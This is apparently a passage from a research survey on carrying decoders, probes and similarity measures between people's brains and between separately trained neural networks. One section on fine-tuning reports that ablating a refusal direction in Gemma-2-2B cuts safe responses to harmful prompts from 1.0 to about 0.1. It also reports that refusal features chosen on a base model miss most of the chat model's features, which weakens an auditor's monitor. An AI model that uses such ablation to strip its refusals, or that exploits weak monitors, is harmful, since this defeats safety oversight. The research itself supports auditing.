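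The calibration runs in two stages. The new person's 200 responses are unlabelled, so the system knows the candidate pictures but not which picture produced which response. In the first stage, it predicts from the image features how the average person would respond to each candidate. It pairs the responses with these predictions, partly by checking that nearby responses are matched with nearby predictions (the idea behind matching anchors without known pairs), and fits a shift and a rotation to the pairs. In the second stage, it repeats the matching against the image vectors.

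Zuo and colleagues tested this on ten people, treating each in turn as new. With the same encoder, aligning directly to the images gave 67.5% accuracy, and aligning first to the average person gave 78.4%. With a second type of encoder, accuracy was 66.8% and 73.4%. All ten people improved with both encoders. On fMRI from the Natural Scenes Dataset, replacing only the first-stage target raised accuracy from 70.5% to 86.9% on a choice among 907 pictures.

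The gain was much smaller, from 18.2% to 20.2%, on recordings from a consumer-grade device with 32 electrodes, and only 13 of the 20 people improved.

Other results concern differences between people. Zuo and colleagues fitted maps on half of the pictures, using the correct pairs, and tested them on the other half. A shift and a rotation raised the rate of correct identification from 53.7% to 89.4%, and more flexible maps did worse. Ferrante and colleagues did not use this kind of held-out test when they compared ridge regression with hyperalignment. Wang and colleagues also found Procrustes methods slightly worse than ridge regression on held-out pictures, but they had 6,000 training responses per person. The variety of people mattered too. Averaging ten recordings from each of eight people gave 83.2% retrieval, compared with 76.5% for one person recorded eighty times.

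These results don't establish that people's brains share the deviation $\delta_i$. All the vectors come from one encoder, and Zuo and colleagues point out that everyone's vectors would also share the encoder's own errors on a picture. The method works either way, but it needs a group of people who have all seen the same pictures. The test also averaged repeated brain recordings for each picture, which a live system would not have.

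### Predicting a new person's responses

All the decoders so far infer a stimulus or a cued action from brain activity. An *encoding model* works in the opposite direction, predicting the response of each voxel in one particular brain from features of a stimulus.

Van Uden, Nastase and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Semantic Encoding in a Common Neural Representational Space*, recorded 18 people watching an hour of a nature documentary and described each moment with word vectors for the animals, actions and scenery on screen. They trained encoding models on 17 people's responses to three-quarters of the film, then predicted the remaining person's responses to the other quarter. Aligning the brains by anatomy blurred the predictions, so that neighbouring points on the cortex seemed to respond to the same things. Hyperalignment restored the detail, and models trained on the other 17 people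 then predicted a person's responses better than models trained on that person's own data.

They fitted rotations in overlapping patches of cortex 20 millimetres in radius, so that no point drew on distant areas. They mapped the group's responses from the common space into the new person's brain using the transpose of that person's matrix. The transpose of a rotation is its inverse, but a sum of overlapping rotations isn't quite a rotation, so the mapping back is approximate.

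Tang and Huth (2026), in *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models*, use regression for both steps. They had four people listen to ten hours of stories, and treated each in turn as the new person and the other three as home people. One regression, $\beta_R$, predicts the home people's responses $R$ from features $X$ of the words. Another, $\gamma$, predicts the new person's responses $G$ from the home people's, using a short set of stories that everyone heard:

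$$R_{\text{large}} \approx X_{\text{large}}\,\beta_R, \qquad G_{\text{small}} \approx R_{\text{small}}\,\gamma, \qquad \beta^{*} = \beta_R\,\gamma$$

The product $\beta^{*}$ is a combined model that maps words directly to the new person's voxels. Tang and Huth compared it with a ceiling model trained on five hours of the same person's responses to different stories. When both used the same amount of data from the new person, such as 24 minutes, the combined model came closer to the ceiling than a model trained on that person alone, and it better predicted responses to a story not used in training. The advantage shrank with more data but remained at three hours.

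The agreement with the ceiling model was far from complete. For each voxel, Tang and Huth listed the 20 words (out of 10,470) that each model predicted would excite it most. The lists overlapped by a little over 10%, or about two words in twenty, compared with 0.19% by chance.

They also fitted $\gamma$ on silent films instead of stories. Twenty minutes of nearly wordless animation was enough to transfer a model of word meanings to a new person's brain, and the transferred model matched the story-based ceiling model in most regions outside the visual and auditory areas. A comparison model, trained on the new person's responses to the same films and on written descriptions of them, did worse, and more film didn't close the gap. The method could therefore map language areas in children, or in people who can't follow a story.

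Each of the new person's voxels is predicted as a weighted sum of the home people's voxels, so $\beta^{*}$ can't contain a response to anything that no home person responds to. Chen and colleagues' transferred autoencoders had a similar limit, set by the width of the smaller model. Adding home people should relax the limit on $\beta^{*}$, and predictions did improve with each one, though most of the gain came from the second. The main thing the combined model captures about an individual is where in that person's brain the shared responses are.

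### Between-person agreement as a yardstick

No decoder will transfer perfectly between two people, so it makes little sense to demand that a network match a brain perfectly. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose to judge a network by how closely two brains match each other. Given a distance $\mathcal{M}$ between sets of responses, they collect

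$$\Delta_{\text{organism}} = \{\mathcal{M}(X_i, X_j) : i \neq j\}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{model}} = \{\mathcal{M}(X_m, X_i)\}$$

where $X_i$ and $X_j$ are the responses of two people or animals and $X_m$ those of the network. The network passes if a statistical test can't tell the two sets apart and the network's distances are not systematically larger.

By this standard, some networks match a brain nearly as well as another brain does. Feather and colleagues report that models reach about 90% of the agreement between animals in the part of the macaque brain that recognises objects, and nearly as much in the mouse visual cortex. In a frontal area of the primate brain, the best models fall far short of the agreement between animals.

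The same baseline applies to neural networks. Before moving a decoder from one architecture to another, researchers can test it between copies of one architecture trained from different random initializations. Bansal and colleagues made this comparison for stitching, and McCann's nine copies of Pythia could serve the same purpose for sparse autoencoders. Without this baseline, researchers can't tell whether a drop in performance comes from the difference in architecture or would have occurred anyway.

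Transfer between people is harder to use directly as a benchmark for transfer between networks. The finger classifier kept 92% of its advantage over guessing when transferred between people, and Sadeghi and Becker's probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81 to 91% of theirs between language models. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first is based on four-way accuracy and the second on AUROC. Finger presses are also much simpler to decode than whether a statement is true.

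Brain recordings are also noisier than a network's hidden states. A network given the same input twice computes the same hidden state, apart from rounding, but a person shown the same picture twice produces two different recordings because attention drifts and the scanner is imprecise. Each voxel also pools many neurons. Noise lowers the agreement between two people, which makes that agreement an easier benchmark for a network to match. Feather and colleagues therefore divide each raw score by the square root of the product of two reliabilities, one for the recordings and one for the fitted map. If the raw correlation is 0.40 and the reliabilities are 0.64 and 0.81, the corrected score is 0.40 / 0.72, or about 0.56.

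Brain studies also involve very few individuals. Much of the work on picture reconstruction uses data from the same four people in the Natural Scenes Dataset. With three animals and a symmetric distance, there are only three distances between animals ($\Delta_{\text{organism}}$) and three model distances ($\Delta_{\text{model}}$). Even if every model distance is larger than every distance between animals, the smallest possible p-value in a two-sided rank test is 2/20, or 0.1, so no network could fail that part of the test at the usual threshold of 0.05. Researchers can train dozens of copies of a small network, so the equivalent test between networks doesn't have to be this weak.

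People also have a common starting point that separately trained networks lack. They belong to one species, their brains develop similarly, and they grow up seeing many of the same things. That is why anatomical alignment still scored 46% on fingers, where chance was 25%, whereas Bakker and Louizos's probes did no better than chance when copied between two language models of identical shape. Agreement between people reflects inherited structure as well as learning, so it doesn't indicate how far two networks would converge through training alone.

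The brain experiments hardly test whether a decoder can predict another person's mistakes. Their labels are the picture on the screen, the words in the story or the finger named by the cue, which are the same for everyone. A test like the one Ashuach and colleagues ran on language models would need trials in which two people saw the same picture but reported different things, and a decoder trained on one person would have to predict the other's report.

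## Why separately trained networks can be matched, and what architecture and training data change

Separately trained networks start from different random weights, yet a single matrix can often convert one network's hidden states into another's well enough that a probe trained on the second network works on the converted states. A theorem partly explains this for the final hidden state. There is less theory for earlier layers, where most of the evidence comes from measurement.

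### Networks with identical outputs

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied models with the usual output layer, whose probability for output $y$ on input $x$ is proportional to an exponential:

$$p(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the final hidden state, a list of $M$ numbers, and $g(y)$ is the row of the output layer for $y$. This setup covers GPT-style language models, most classifiers and several self-supervised methods. Suppose two such models, A and B, have the same width and give the same probabilities for every input. Roeder and colleagues proved that, under one further condition, a single matrix then converts B's final state into A's on every input. They call this *linear identifiability*.

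The proof is short. Pick two outputs, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and divide their probabilities. The constant of proportionality is the same for both outputs, so it cancels. Both models give the same ratio, so taking logarithms leaves

$$\big(g_A(y_1)-g_A(y_2)\big)\cdot f_A(x) = \big(g_B(y_1)-g_B(y_2)\big)\cdot f_B(x)$$

Each pair of outputs supplies one equation of this kind. Take $M$ pairs, and put A's difference vectors in the columns of a matrix $L_A$ and B's in the columns of $L_B$. Then

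$$L_A^{\top} f_A(x) = L_B^{\top} f_B(x) \quad\text{and so}\quad f_A(x) = \big(L_A^{\top}\big)^{-1} L_B^{\top}\, f_B(x)$$

The matrix depends only on the two output layers, not on $x$, so in this idealised case it could be found without paired inputs.

For example, suppose both models have a width of 2 and choose among the words "good", "bad" and "okay". A's output rows are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and B's are (1, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 0). On some review, A's state is (2, 1) and B's is (1.5, 0.5). Both give the scores 2, 1 and 0, so their probabilities agree. The differences from "okay" give

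$$f_A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} f_B$$

which sends (1.5, 0.5) to (2, 1), and works for every other review too. This matrix stretches and shears, so the theorem doesn't promise a rotation.

The further condition, *diversity*, is that the $M$ difference vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least $M+1$ outputs. The smallest GPT-2 has enough outputs, with about 50,000 tokens and a width of 768. A ten-class image classifier with a 512-entry final state can't satisfy the condition. Its ten output rows have at most nine independent differences, so its probabilities leave most of the state undetermined.

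The theorem doesn't help predict mistakes that only one network makes, because two networks with the same probabilities on every input also make the same mistakes.

Real networks never match exactly, so Roeder and colleagues measured how closely they match. They used *canonical correlation analysis* (CCA), which finds one direction in each network so that the states' projections onto the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then repeats this with further pairs of directions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The mean of these correlations is 1 when an invertible matrix maps one network's states to the other's. In self-supervised image networks trained on CIFAR-10, the mean rose with more training, more data and more hidden units. The researchers also compared the four public sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The final states matched better than those at three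 earlier layers, as one would expect from the theorem, although the four models differ in width and outputs and so don't meet its conditions.

That leaves the middle layers, where researchers place most probes. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) covers any layer of a broad class of models, including next-token predictors. It proves that networks that reach the same optimum have nearly the same internal states, up to a rigid transformation such as a rotation, if the later layers don't flatten or magnify small differences too much. This fits the rotations McCann found between copies of Pythia, but the theorem assumes better training than any real network gets.

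### Networks with nearly identical outputs

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two networks can have almost the same outputs while their internal states are far from linearly related. They measured the difference between outputs with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of the two networks' probabilities, which is zero only when the outputs agree exactly.

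The idea behind their proof works with four classes and two dimensions. Each output row is the class's own state multiplied by 15.

| Class | State in network A | State in network B |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| dog | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| truck | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| ship | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

Both networks give the right class a probability above 99.9999%, so the KL divergence between their outputs is tiny. But no affine map takes one network's states to the other's. Affine maps preserve midpoints, and in A the midpoint between cat and truck is also the midpoint between dog and ship, while in B those midpoints are (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5). A linear probe for vehicles works perfectly on A, where truck and ship are next to each other, but none works on B, where they lie on opposite sides with the animals between them.

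In a simulation of this kind, Nielsen and colleagues lengthened the output rows from 3 to 18. The KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001. They found something similar in real classifiers. Two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with two-dimensional final states, had almost equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18) but a mean canonical correlation of 0.55. One network placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. This pair is weaker evidence than the theorem because the networks' outputs weren't close (their KL divergence was about 1.1), and because representing ten classes in two dimensions forces some arbitrary choice of neighbours.

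The KL divergence misses the rearrangement because it gives almost no weight to outputs that both networks consider very unlikely. On a picture of a cat, A's score for dog is 0 and B's is −15, but both probabilities are negligible. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the scores themselves, shifted so that each network's scores average zero. If $u_A(x)$ and $u_B(x)$ are the two lists of scores, the distance is

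$$d_{\text{logit}} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x \lVert u_A(x) - u_B(x)\rVert^2}$$

In the four-class example, the logit distance is $\sqrt{15^2 + 15^2}$, or about 21. A small logit distance provably guarantees that the two networks have closely related final states and share linearly readable concepts.

A small KL divergence gives a guarantee only if every probability stays above some floor $\tau$:

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4(\ln \tau)^2}{\tau}\, d_{\text{KL}}$$

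With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can't exceed 1/50,000, which makes the multiplier at least 23 million. Even a KL divergence of 0.001 then allows a squared logit distance of over 23,000, so the guarantee is too weak to be useful for a language model.

In *distillation*, a developer trains a student network to copy a teacher's outputs, usually by minimising the KL divergence. In Nielsen and colleagues' experiments on images, students trained this way could match the teacher's predictions and still lose concepts that a linear probe could read in the teacher. Students trained on logit distance kept more of these concepts. An auditor's probe may therefore fail on a distilled model even when the model's answers match the original's.

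Current theory doesn't explain why transfer works as often as it does. Ordinary training seems to make networks more alike internally than their outputs require. Width may be part of the reason. When Nielsen and colleagues trained networks of 16 to 256 units on an artificial task, the wider networks learned output distributions and internal states that were more similar to each other. Csiszárik and colleagues found a similar effect of width on stitching.

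### Similarity scores as averages over decoders

Researchers often judge whether two networks match from CKA, without fitting any map. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, worked out what such scores mean for decoding. Suppose a researcher picks a target value for each input, fits the best linear decoder separately on each network with a penalty on large weights, and takes the dot product of the two lists of predictions. If $\hat z_X$ and $\hat z_Y$ are the predictions from the two networks' states, and the average runs over random targets $z$ with uncorrelated entries, then

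$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z[\hat z_X \cdot \hat z_Y]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_z[\hat z_X \cdot \hat z_X]\;\mathbb{E}_z[\hat z_Y \cdot \hat z_Y]}}$$

CKA is the average agreement between the two networks' decoders over all possible tasks. Penalising the size of the decoders' predictions instead of their weights gives a score based on CCA.

A high average can hide complete failure on the one task that matters. Suppose two networks, A and B, process four restaurant reviews, and both strongly represent each review's length. A also weakly represents whether the review is favourable, and B weakly represents whether it mentions the price.

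| Review | Mentions price | A's state | B's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| favourable, long | yes | (10, 1) | (10, 1) |
| favourable, short | no | (−10, 1) | (−10, −1) |
| unfavourable, long | no | (10, −1) | (10, −1) |
| unfavourable, short | yes | (−10, −1) | (−10, 1) |

The CKA is 160,000/160,016, or 0.9999. A probe on A's second entry separates favourable from unfavourable reviews perfectly, but no linear probe on B can exceed an AUROC of 0.5. CKA gives the most weight to the directions along which the states vary most, which here is length. The mean squared canonical correlation, which ignores how strongly each network represents a feature, is 0.5 for the same pair.

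Harvey and colleagues also show how to find the tasks on which two networks' decoders agree most and least, using the largest and smallest eigenvalues of a matrix built from both sets of states. In *Constructing Representational Similarity Metrics Through Linear Decoding*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2025) looked for the task on which decoders for AlexNet and a person's visual area V4 agree least, using responses to 1,000 photographs. The task they found sorts the pictures partly by colour and partly by content. An auditor with a specific probe in mind could measure agreement on that probe's task instead of the average across tasks.

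A similarity score can still bound the cost of a join. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* considers a linear stitching layer and squared error. Let $R_H$ be the home network's own error, $E$ the error left when the best matrix predicts the home network's states from the new network's, and $\kappa$ the most by which the home network's late layers can magnify a change in their input. Then

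$$R_{\text{stitched}} \le \big(\sqrt{R_H} + \kappa\sqrt{E}\,\big)^2$$

With $R_H = 0.04$, $E = 0.01$ and $\kappa = 1$, the joined network's error is at most 0.09. With $\kappa = 10$, the bound rises to 1.44, which guarantees very little. Mai and colleagues also attributed their failed early joins to late layers that magnify small errors. The paper that gives this bound also proves that, just before a linear output layer, the best join does exactly as well as a linear decoder trained directly on the new network's states, as the bird-song joins suggested.

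### Whether networks converge as they improve

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that as networks grow and improve, their hidden states converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even when one learns from images and another from text. The main evidence was that the hidden states of vision and language models become more similar as the models become more capable. If the hypothesis is right, moving decoders between networks should get easier over time.

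Critics mainly object that network width and depth inflate the similarity scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* shows that CKA between unrelated networks is above zero and grows with width. If states vary equally in every direction, it is about $d/(n+d)$ for width $d$ and $n$ inputs. With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated networks of width 768 would score about 0.43, and two of width 4,096 about 0.80. Real states vary mostly along a few directions, which makes the effect smaller. Reporting the best pair of layers also inflates scores as depth grows, because two 12-layer networks offer 144 pairs and two 48-layer networks offer 2,304.

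Larger models are wider and deeper, so their scores would rise even without any convergence. A score based on shared nearest neighbours has a much lower chance level, $k/(n-1)$, which is 1% for ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs and doesn't depend on width. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* reports that agreement on nearest neighbours remained after correcting for chance, and still grew with model size. That growth largely disappeared for CKA and for distances after the best rotation, so the networks agree on which examples are close together but not on how close they are.

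Shared neighbours are not enough for a linear probe to transfer. In the four-class example, suppose each class forms a tight cluster with the same internal layout in both networks. Every picture would then have the same nearest neighbours in A and B, but no affine map would connect the two sets of representations, and a vehicle probe would still fail. The correction removes the evidence that overall similarity grows with scale, but it doesn't show that decoders can't transfer, and how well any particular pair can be matched remains open.

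### Comparing what directions do

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared the effects that directions in the hidden state have on the output. For each word, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, now or later in the text. A Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that describes how small changes in one list of numbers change another. If $h_{\ell,p}$ is the state at layer $\ell$ and token $p$, $h_{L,p'}$ the final state at token $p'$, and $u_t$ the output row for word $t$, then

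$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{p' \ge p} \frac{\partial h_{L,p'}}{\partial h_{\ell,p}}\Big], \qquad v_t = J_\ell^{\top} u_t$$

The average runs over ordinary passages of text. They call the collection of all the vectors $v_t$ the model's *J-space*.

One study compared 23 language models from five families, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters, using 1,456 words that are single tokens in all five families' tokenizers. For each pair of models from different families, it measured whether the same words point in similar directions, using a version of CKA corrected for the chance baseline. The score rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 near the end, compared with 0.002 when the words were shuffled. Much of this similarity exists before the intermediate layers do any computation, since the output layers alone score 0.64. Within a family, the score rose with size only up to about a billion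 parameters and then levelled off, which is weak evidence that models keep converging as they grow.

They then fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and used it to move the vectors of 300 other words from one language model to another. They tested whether a moved vector shifts the probabilities of thousands of other words in the same pattern as the second model's own vector for the same word. In late layers, the rank correlation between the two patterns was 0.72, against 0.78 for an unrestricted linear map, so a rotation can move most of what a linear map can. But ordinary hidden states gave higher correlations, 0.81 with a rotation and 0.89 with a linear map, so for text J-space had no advantage over the maps described earlier.

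The stronger results came from moving vectors from language models into networks that process images. One was Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about pictures. Adding the moved vector for "elephant" minus "dog" to the image patches of a dog photograph should make Qwen3-VL report an elephant. In SDXL, which generates images from text prompts, the moved vector should override the prompt. The table compares the moved vectors with the receiving network's own vectors.

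| New network | Measure | Moved from language models | Its own vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, two photos side by side | names the new object only in the altered half | 92% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, whole photos | names the new object | 87% | 99% |
| SDXL | draws the new object | 55% | 89% |
| ImageNet classifiers | rise in the class's score | 3.10 | 13.5 |

Shuffled controls were near zero in every row. GloVe, a set of word vectors built from how often words occur near each other, is a better baseline. Rotated GloVe vectors made Qwen3-VL name the new object 51% of the time and SDXL draw it 43% of the time, so a good part of the transfer requires only rough information about which words are similar.

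Qwen3-VL and SDXL both learned from pictures paired with text, which could have created the match. As a control, Murphy and Brostow used 19 ImageNet vision transformers, which learned from pictures and class numbers without text. They fitted each rotation on nearly 600 class names and tested it on 120 others. Vectors transferred in both directions for all 437 pairings of a classifier and a language model, but with only 20 to 23% of the effect of the new network's own vector. About two-thirds of the rise in score also went to closely related classes. The moved vector raised the right class above all its near relatives in 47% of tests, against 29% by chance, so it mostly pushes the classifier towards the right kind of object.

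Even these classifiers have some connection to language, because ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English words. Self-supervised DINOv2 vision networks, which train without such labels, did worse. They matched language models in their hidden states, but in J-space they matched them less well than networks with random layers did. Training to produce named categories may explain the difference, although DINOv2 also learned from different images.

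These tests show that a direction with a known effect in one network has a similar effect in another, which extends the results on steering between language models to images. None of the tests predicts what a network will do with an ordinary input.

### Which coordinate changes an architecture allows

A network's design determines which changes to its internal axes leave its outputs the same. Godfrey and colleagues worked these out for common activation functions, which a network applies to each number between its matrices. Murphy and Brostow did the same for the normalisation step in most transformers.

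| What the next layer does to the state first | Changes of axes that it can undo |
|---|---|
| nothing, only a matrix | any invertible matrix |
| divides the state by its overall size (RMSNorm) | a rotation or reflection, with one common scale |
| sets negative entries to zero (ReLU) | reordering entries and multiplying each by a positive number |
| applies an S-shaped curve to each entry (sigmoid) | reordering entries |

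Rotations work with normalisation because they don't change a state's length, so the next matrix can reverse them. A stretch changes the length of some states more than others, and no fixed matrix can correct for that once normalisation has divided each state by its length.

Godfrey and colleagues tested the ReLU rule on a five-layer image network with about 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They applied either a change the rule permits or a random rotation to one layer, froze the network up to that point and trained the rest for another 50 passes through the data. Accuracy fell considerably more with the rotation. Researchers should therefore start with a reordering when matching two networks at a ReLU layer, and with a rotation when matching two transformers.

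The table describes different versions of the same network, but two separately trained networks could differ beyond the permitted ways. Murphy and Brostow replaced the normalisation in a small vision transformer with another operation, and a rotation still recovered as much of the best linear map's effect as before. They suggest that the networks must also have learned the same relations among concepts, the hypothesis they set out to test.

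### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the least, since the new network starts with the home network's axes. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, then applied them without any map to the chat models built from those base models. Each autoencoder had 65,536 features, of which 100 could be active at once.

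Moving from a base model to its chat version usually also changes the text, from web pages to conversations. Galichin and colleagues separated the two effects by also running the base model on conversations. This alone raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat model added only another 2 to 3%. Autoencoders trained on the chat models did about 9% better than those borrowed from the base models, despite seeing only a quarter as much text. The Qwen models lost almost nothing, which the researchers attribute to the conversations already in the base models' training data.

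Features can change their role between the base and chat models even when reconstruction is good. The researchers ranked features in Gemma-2-2B by how much more they respond to harmful than to harmless instructions. Only 5 of the chat model's top 64 features were also in the base model's top 64. Combining the chat model's 64 features gave a direction that controls refusal, and removing it lowered the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 1.0 to about 0.1. Removing the direction built from the base model's features lowered that share only to about 0.7.

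The autoencoder could therefore be reused after fine-tuning, but a choice of features made on the base model could not. An auditor who selected refusal features before fine-tuning would have monitored mostly the wrong ones. This is consistent with the small losses Tsatsos found for probes that detect harmful requests, because refusing is a new behaviour but learning it doesn't change what a prompt asks for. The evidence on refusal features comes from one small model.

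### Architecture

The effect of architecture is harder to isolate, because public networks of different designs usually differ in other ways too. Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, rotated the states of many networks into one shared space, using much the same procedure as hyperalignment. They then took a network's state for a new picture and checked whether the nearest state in another network belonged to the same picture. The table gives the success rate for some of their 21 supervised vision networks on 5,000 new pictures, where chance is 0.02%.

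| Network | Type | Right picture found |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 86.7% |
| VGG-16 | convolutional | 81.2% |
| Swin-T | transformer | 81.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 77.3% |
| AlexNet | convolutional | 75.8% |
| Swin-B | transformer | 68.7% |
| ConvNeXt L | convolutional | 64.9% |
| ViT-T/16 | transformer | 64.4% |

Rotations preserve a lot of detail even between networks with very different designs. But the ranking can't show how much detail is lost by changing the architecture, because size varies along with design, and within the Swin and ConvNeXt families the larger networks did worse. The pool also contains 14 convolutional networks and 7 transformers, so the shared space lies closer to the convolutional ones, and a ResNet has four other ResNets to match. Isolating the effect of architecture would require networks of equal size and accuracy, with equal numbers of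 each design.

In Saha and colleagues' shared space for language models, Llama3-8B identified the right text among 300 in 97% of cases, Qwen2.5-1.5B in 55%, and the still smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B in 93%. Neither size nor family explains these differences. Bakker and Louizos's probes failed on GPT-OSS, and they could not say whether its specialised sub-networks were the cause.

Transformers and state-space models such as Mamba differ more fundamentally. A transformer can look back at every earlier token, while Mamba keeps a fixed-size memory that it updates at each token. Linear identifiability still covers such a pair because, as Nielsen and colleagues point out, the layers before the final state can have any design, as long as both models have the same outputs and the same final width. The theorem gives no guarantee for the middle layers. Grant's counting networks are a reason for caution, since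 states mostly couldn't be swapped between the transformers and the recurrent networks, which carry a memory forward as Mamba does.

A clean test of architecture's effect would keep the text, tokenizer and width the same, and compare how well the two architectures match each other with how well two copies of each match when trained from different random seeds. Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M come close to meeting the first requirement, since both have a width of 768, use the same tokenizer and were trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text.

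### Training data and the inputs on which networks differ

The effects of training data are easier to isolate when the architecture stays fixed, as in the experiments by Lenc and Vedaldi and by Bansal and colleagues that joined parts of different networks. Comparisons across modalities are much less controlled because a language model and an ImageNet classifier differ in data, objective, size and architecture at once. The low transfer between them in J-space therefore cannot be attributed to any one of these differences. The classifiers' own vectors had much larger effects than the transferred ones, possibly because few of a language model's words correspond to any of the 1,000 image classes.

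Saha and colleagues also asked which inputs different networks represent similarly. For each image, they averaged the similarity of the networks' internal states across all the networks, after rotating them into alignment. Typical examples of a class scored high, and cluttered or ambiguous images scored low. The ranking was much the same for convolutional networks and transformers, and for supervised and self-supervised networks, but networks with random weights gave an unrelated ranking.

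The score also rose with the number of networks that gave a picture the same label, whether or not that label was right. Because the states match worst on inputs where the networks disagree, an average measure of fit between two networks is too optimistic for predicting mistakes that only one of them makes.
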